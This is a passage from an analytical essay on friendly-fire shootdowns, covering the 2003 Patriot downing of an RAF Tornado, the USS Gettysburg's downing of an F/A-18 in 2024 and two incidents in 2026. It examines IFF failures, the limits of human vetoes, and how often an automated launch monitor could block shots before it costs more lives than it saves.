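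Coalition aircraft used several types of IFF, including an encrypted one called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. The RAF board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the shot. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 successfully before the engines started. There is no firm evidence that the transponder replied to any challenge during the mission. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit.

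The board counted the battery's failure to load the Mode 1 codes as another contributory factor. However, if the power failure had silenced the whole transponder, Mode 1 would not have helped either, because the two modes shared that transponder and so were not independent monitors.

Patriot's criteria also treated the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. The transponder fault therefore both helped to create the wrong label and removed the check that should have caught it.

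Silence is poor evidence that an aircraft is hostile, even though a valid reply is good evidence that it is friendly. Suppose that 98 per cent of the 41,000 friendly sorties would have answered a challenge. The other 820 would have been silent. Only nine ballistic missiles were engaged, so about 99 per cent of these silent objects would have been friendly. Few of the 820 would have flown like a missile, which is why the other criteria mattered so much. The real reply rate may have been lower, since the Defense Science Board reported that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises.

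After the RAF inquiry, the head of Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete a challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that a cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure. Crews already had procedures for flying with a broken transponder, but could use them only if they knew it was broken.

### The human veto and the missing radio equipment

The Patriot crew could have chosen not to fire on the Tornado, so a human veto was already in place. But the computer showed them a missile symbol, and they had little information to question it with. Their training emphasised reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system. It covered generic threats more than the threat from Iraq or how to recognise false alarms.

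The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. As a result, they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had this picture. The poor connection might also have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes, and could have delayed updates to a friendly-return corridor if one had existed.

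One missing set of equipment could therefore have weakened the human veto, one type of IFF and the corridor at the same time. Multiplying the separate failure rates of these safeguards would have given far too low a chance of them all failing together, as it would have for the safety mechanisms in the Goldsboro bomb.

### When holding fire can kill

Unlike a drone searching for vehicles, a Patriot battery has no dependable safe state, because the object on its radar may be a real missile. In February 1991, a software timing error prevented a Patriot battery from engaging an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A monitor that needlessly blocked a launch could have the same result.

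The 2003 figures allow a rough calculation of how rare needless vetoes have to be. Suppose a monitor would have stopped both shootdowns and saved the three aircrew, but would also have blocked each shot at a real missile with probability v. It would have let through 9v missiles on average. If each of those killed D people, the monitor would have saved more lives than it cost only if

9 × v × D < 3, or v < 1/(3D).

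v has to be below about 7 per cent if each missile would have killed five people, and below 1.2 per cent if it would have killed 28, as at Dhahran. The calculation assumes that every blocked shot would otherwise have succeeded. This is close to what happened, since the Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. A missile with a chemical warhead, which the coalition feared, might have killed many more people, and the limit would then be even lower.

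Littlewood and Rushby's risk formula accounts for the harm from both missed and needless interventions. In air defence both can do severe harm, so a monitor has to be close to perfect at avoiding each.

Holding fire is still safe in some cases, and a simple calculation can identify them. A military spokesperson told *Arms Control Today* that Patriot crews did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). A monitor could predict a ballistic missile's landing point from its path and block the launch of an interceptor if nobody there was at risk. This would not have helped the Tornado, which appeared to be heading for the battery. A crew facing an anti-radiation missile can switch off the radar the missile is following, but some missiles can continue towards the radar's last known position. The troops the battery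 is protecting also have less cover while the radar is off.

A short delay is another compromise. The RAF board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A monitor could require the missile label to last for, say, 15 seconds before allowing a shot. The check would need a clock but no new information. But it would use up a quarter of the minute the crew had, while a missile flying at 800 metres a second came 12 km closer. The battery might lose its chance of a second shot if the first one missed.

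The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. It also expected future wars to put more strain on Patriot, with missiles and aircraft attacking together. Operators would then have less time for each decision, so the recommendation would work only if they had better information as well as a way to intervene.

### USS Gettysburg

The same kind of mistake occurred in the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024. The American cruiser *Gettysburg* was helping to defend the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* against drones and missiles from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation, which found that the cruiser had misidentified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile.

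The cruiser fired at both jets. The first crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times (2025).

The cruiser's IFF equipment had failed intermittently throughout the deployment. The Washington Times (2025) reports that operators had recently changed shifts and the new shift did not know about the fault. The jets appeared as unknown contacts, and people on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and an early-warning aircraft overhead was having radar problems.

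The IFF fault was in the target in the Tornado case and in the firing ship's equipment in the *Gettysburg* case. Both times, people mistook a broken identification system for a working one that had received no reply. A monitor could check for this by regularly challenging an aircraft that the crew already know is friendly. If no reply arrives, the software should stop treating a missing reply as suspicious. An intermittent fault could still occur between checks, but the new shift might have learned of the problem.

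A return corridor might also have helped, because the jets were approaching their own carrier to land. But an anti-ship missile would also head for the carrier, so the monitor would have to combine the jets' position with their speed, height and expected landing time.

The human veto also failed. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute, so even an immediate order might have come in time only for the second jet.

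The Patriot crew had too little information to recognise the Tornado, but the crew of the *Gettysburg* did not use all the information available on their ship. Navy investigators concluded that, given all of that information, the captain's decision to shoot was wrong. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a short official summary, attributes the shootdown to inadequate joint training, crew members' failure to challenge mistakes, and poor cohesion between the ships. These problems were real, and the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. But the summary leaves out the equipment faults, without which the operators might not have needed to guess.

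A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", not just one cruiser. Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the combat system.

The captain had reason to be cautious about incoming missiles, because the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. A monitor that often blocked shots at real cruise missiles could have put the whole crew at risk.

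### Two cases from 2026

The US military has attributed two losses of aircraft in 2026 to mistaken targeting. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters on 2 March, while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. No official explanation of the misidentification appears to have been published since. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that an American soldier had died of injuries from a separate Iranian attack that weekend, an example of the harm that can result when defences fail to stop an attack.

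On 4 December, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later, the military blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" in a preliminary assessment (Lee, 2026, *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz*). It had not identified the other aircraft or confirmed that it hit the F-16 (The Jerusalem Post, *US military says another American aircraft mistakenly targeted F-16 near Hormuz*). A full investigation was under way.

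These cases confirm that forces still mistake friendly aircraft for enemy ones, but the public findings lack the detail needed to test which monitor would have stopped the attacks. Both happened while Iranian drones and missiles were a threat, so holding fire could have endangered the defenders.

### Errors about what the target is

The Patriot battery misidentified the approaching object as an anti-radiation missile. If the object had been one, the crew would have been right to shoot it down, because it was in the permitted airspace, its flight met the written criteria and the rules of engagement allowed self-defence. Every check that accepted the missile label would therefore have allowed the shot. This kind of error belongs in w2, along with an attack on a family's truck inside the engagement area.

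Catching such errors requires evidence about the target that the classifier doesn't have. For the F-16 that attacked the Patriot radar, a list of friendly battery positions might have been enough. It would work like a no-strike list but need frequent updates, because batteries move with the troops they protect.

The best evidence for identifying an aircraft depends on the aircraft's cooperation. Its transponder has to reply, or its pilot has to follow a route that the battery's crew have on record. Armed forces can organise this for their own aircraft, though it failed in both 2003 and 2024. Airliners also transmit identification codes and usually follow planned routes, so an air-defence monitor could check for those. Civilians driving a truck have no transponder and probably don't know that a weapon is searching the road.
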